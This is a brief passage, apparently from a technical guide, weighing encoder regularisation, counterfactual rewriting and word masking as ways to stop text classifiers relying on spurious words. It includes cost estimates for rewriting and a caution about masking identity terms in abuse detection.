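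Keeping the encoder close to its pretrained state, as Chew and colleagues did, requires no extra labels and is worth trying alongside this. Rewriting texts to reverse the label takes more work. At the rate Kaushik and colleagues reported, 500 rewrites would take about 42 hours and cost $325. Each text also needs a correct label before it is rewritten.

Masking is the quickest option for words that clearly carry no information about the label, such as the name of a harbour. Masking identity terms is riskier, judging by Khani and Liang's 500 comments, so a developer who does it should count how many abusive comments containing those terms the classifier misses before and after masking.
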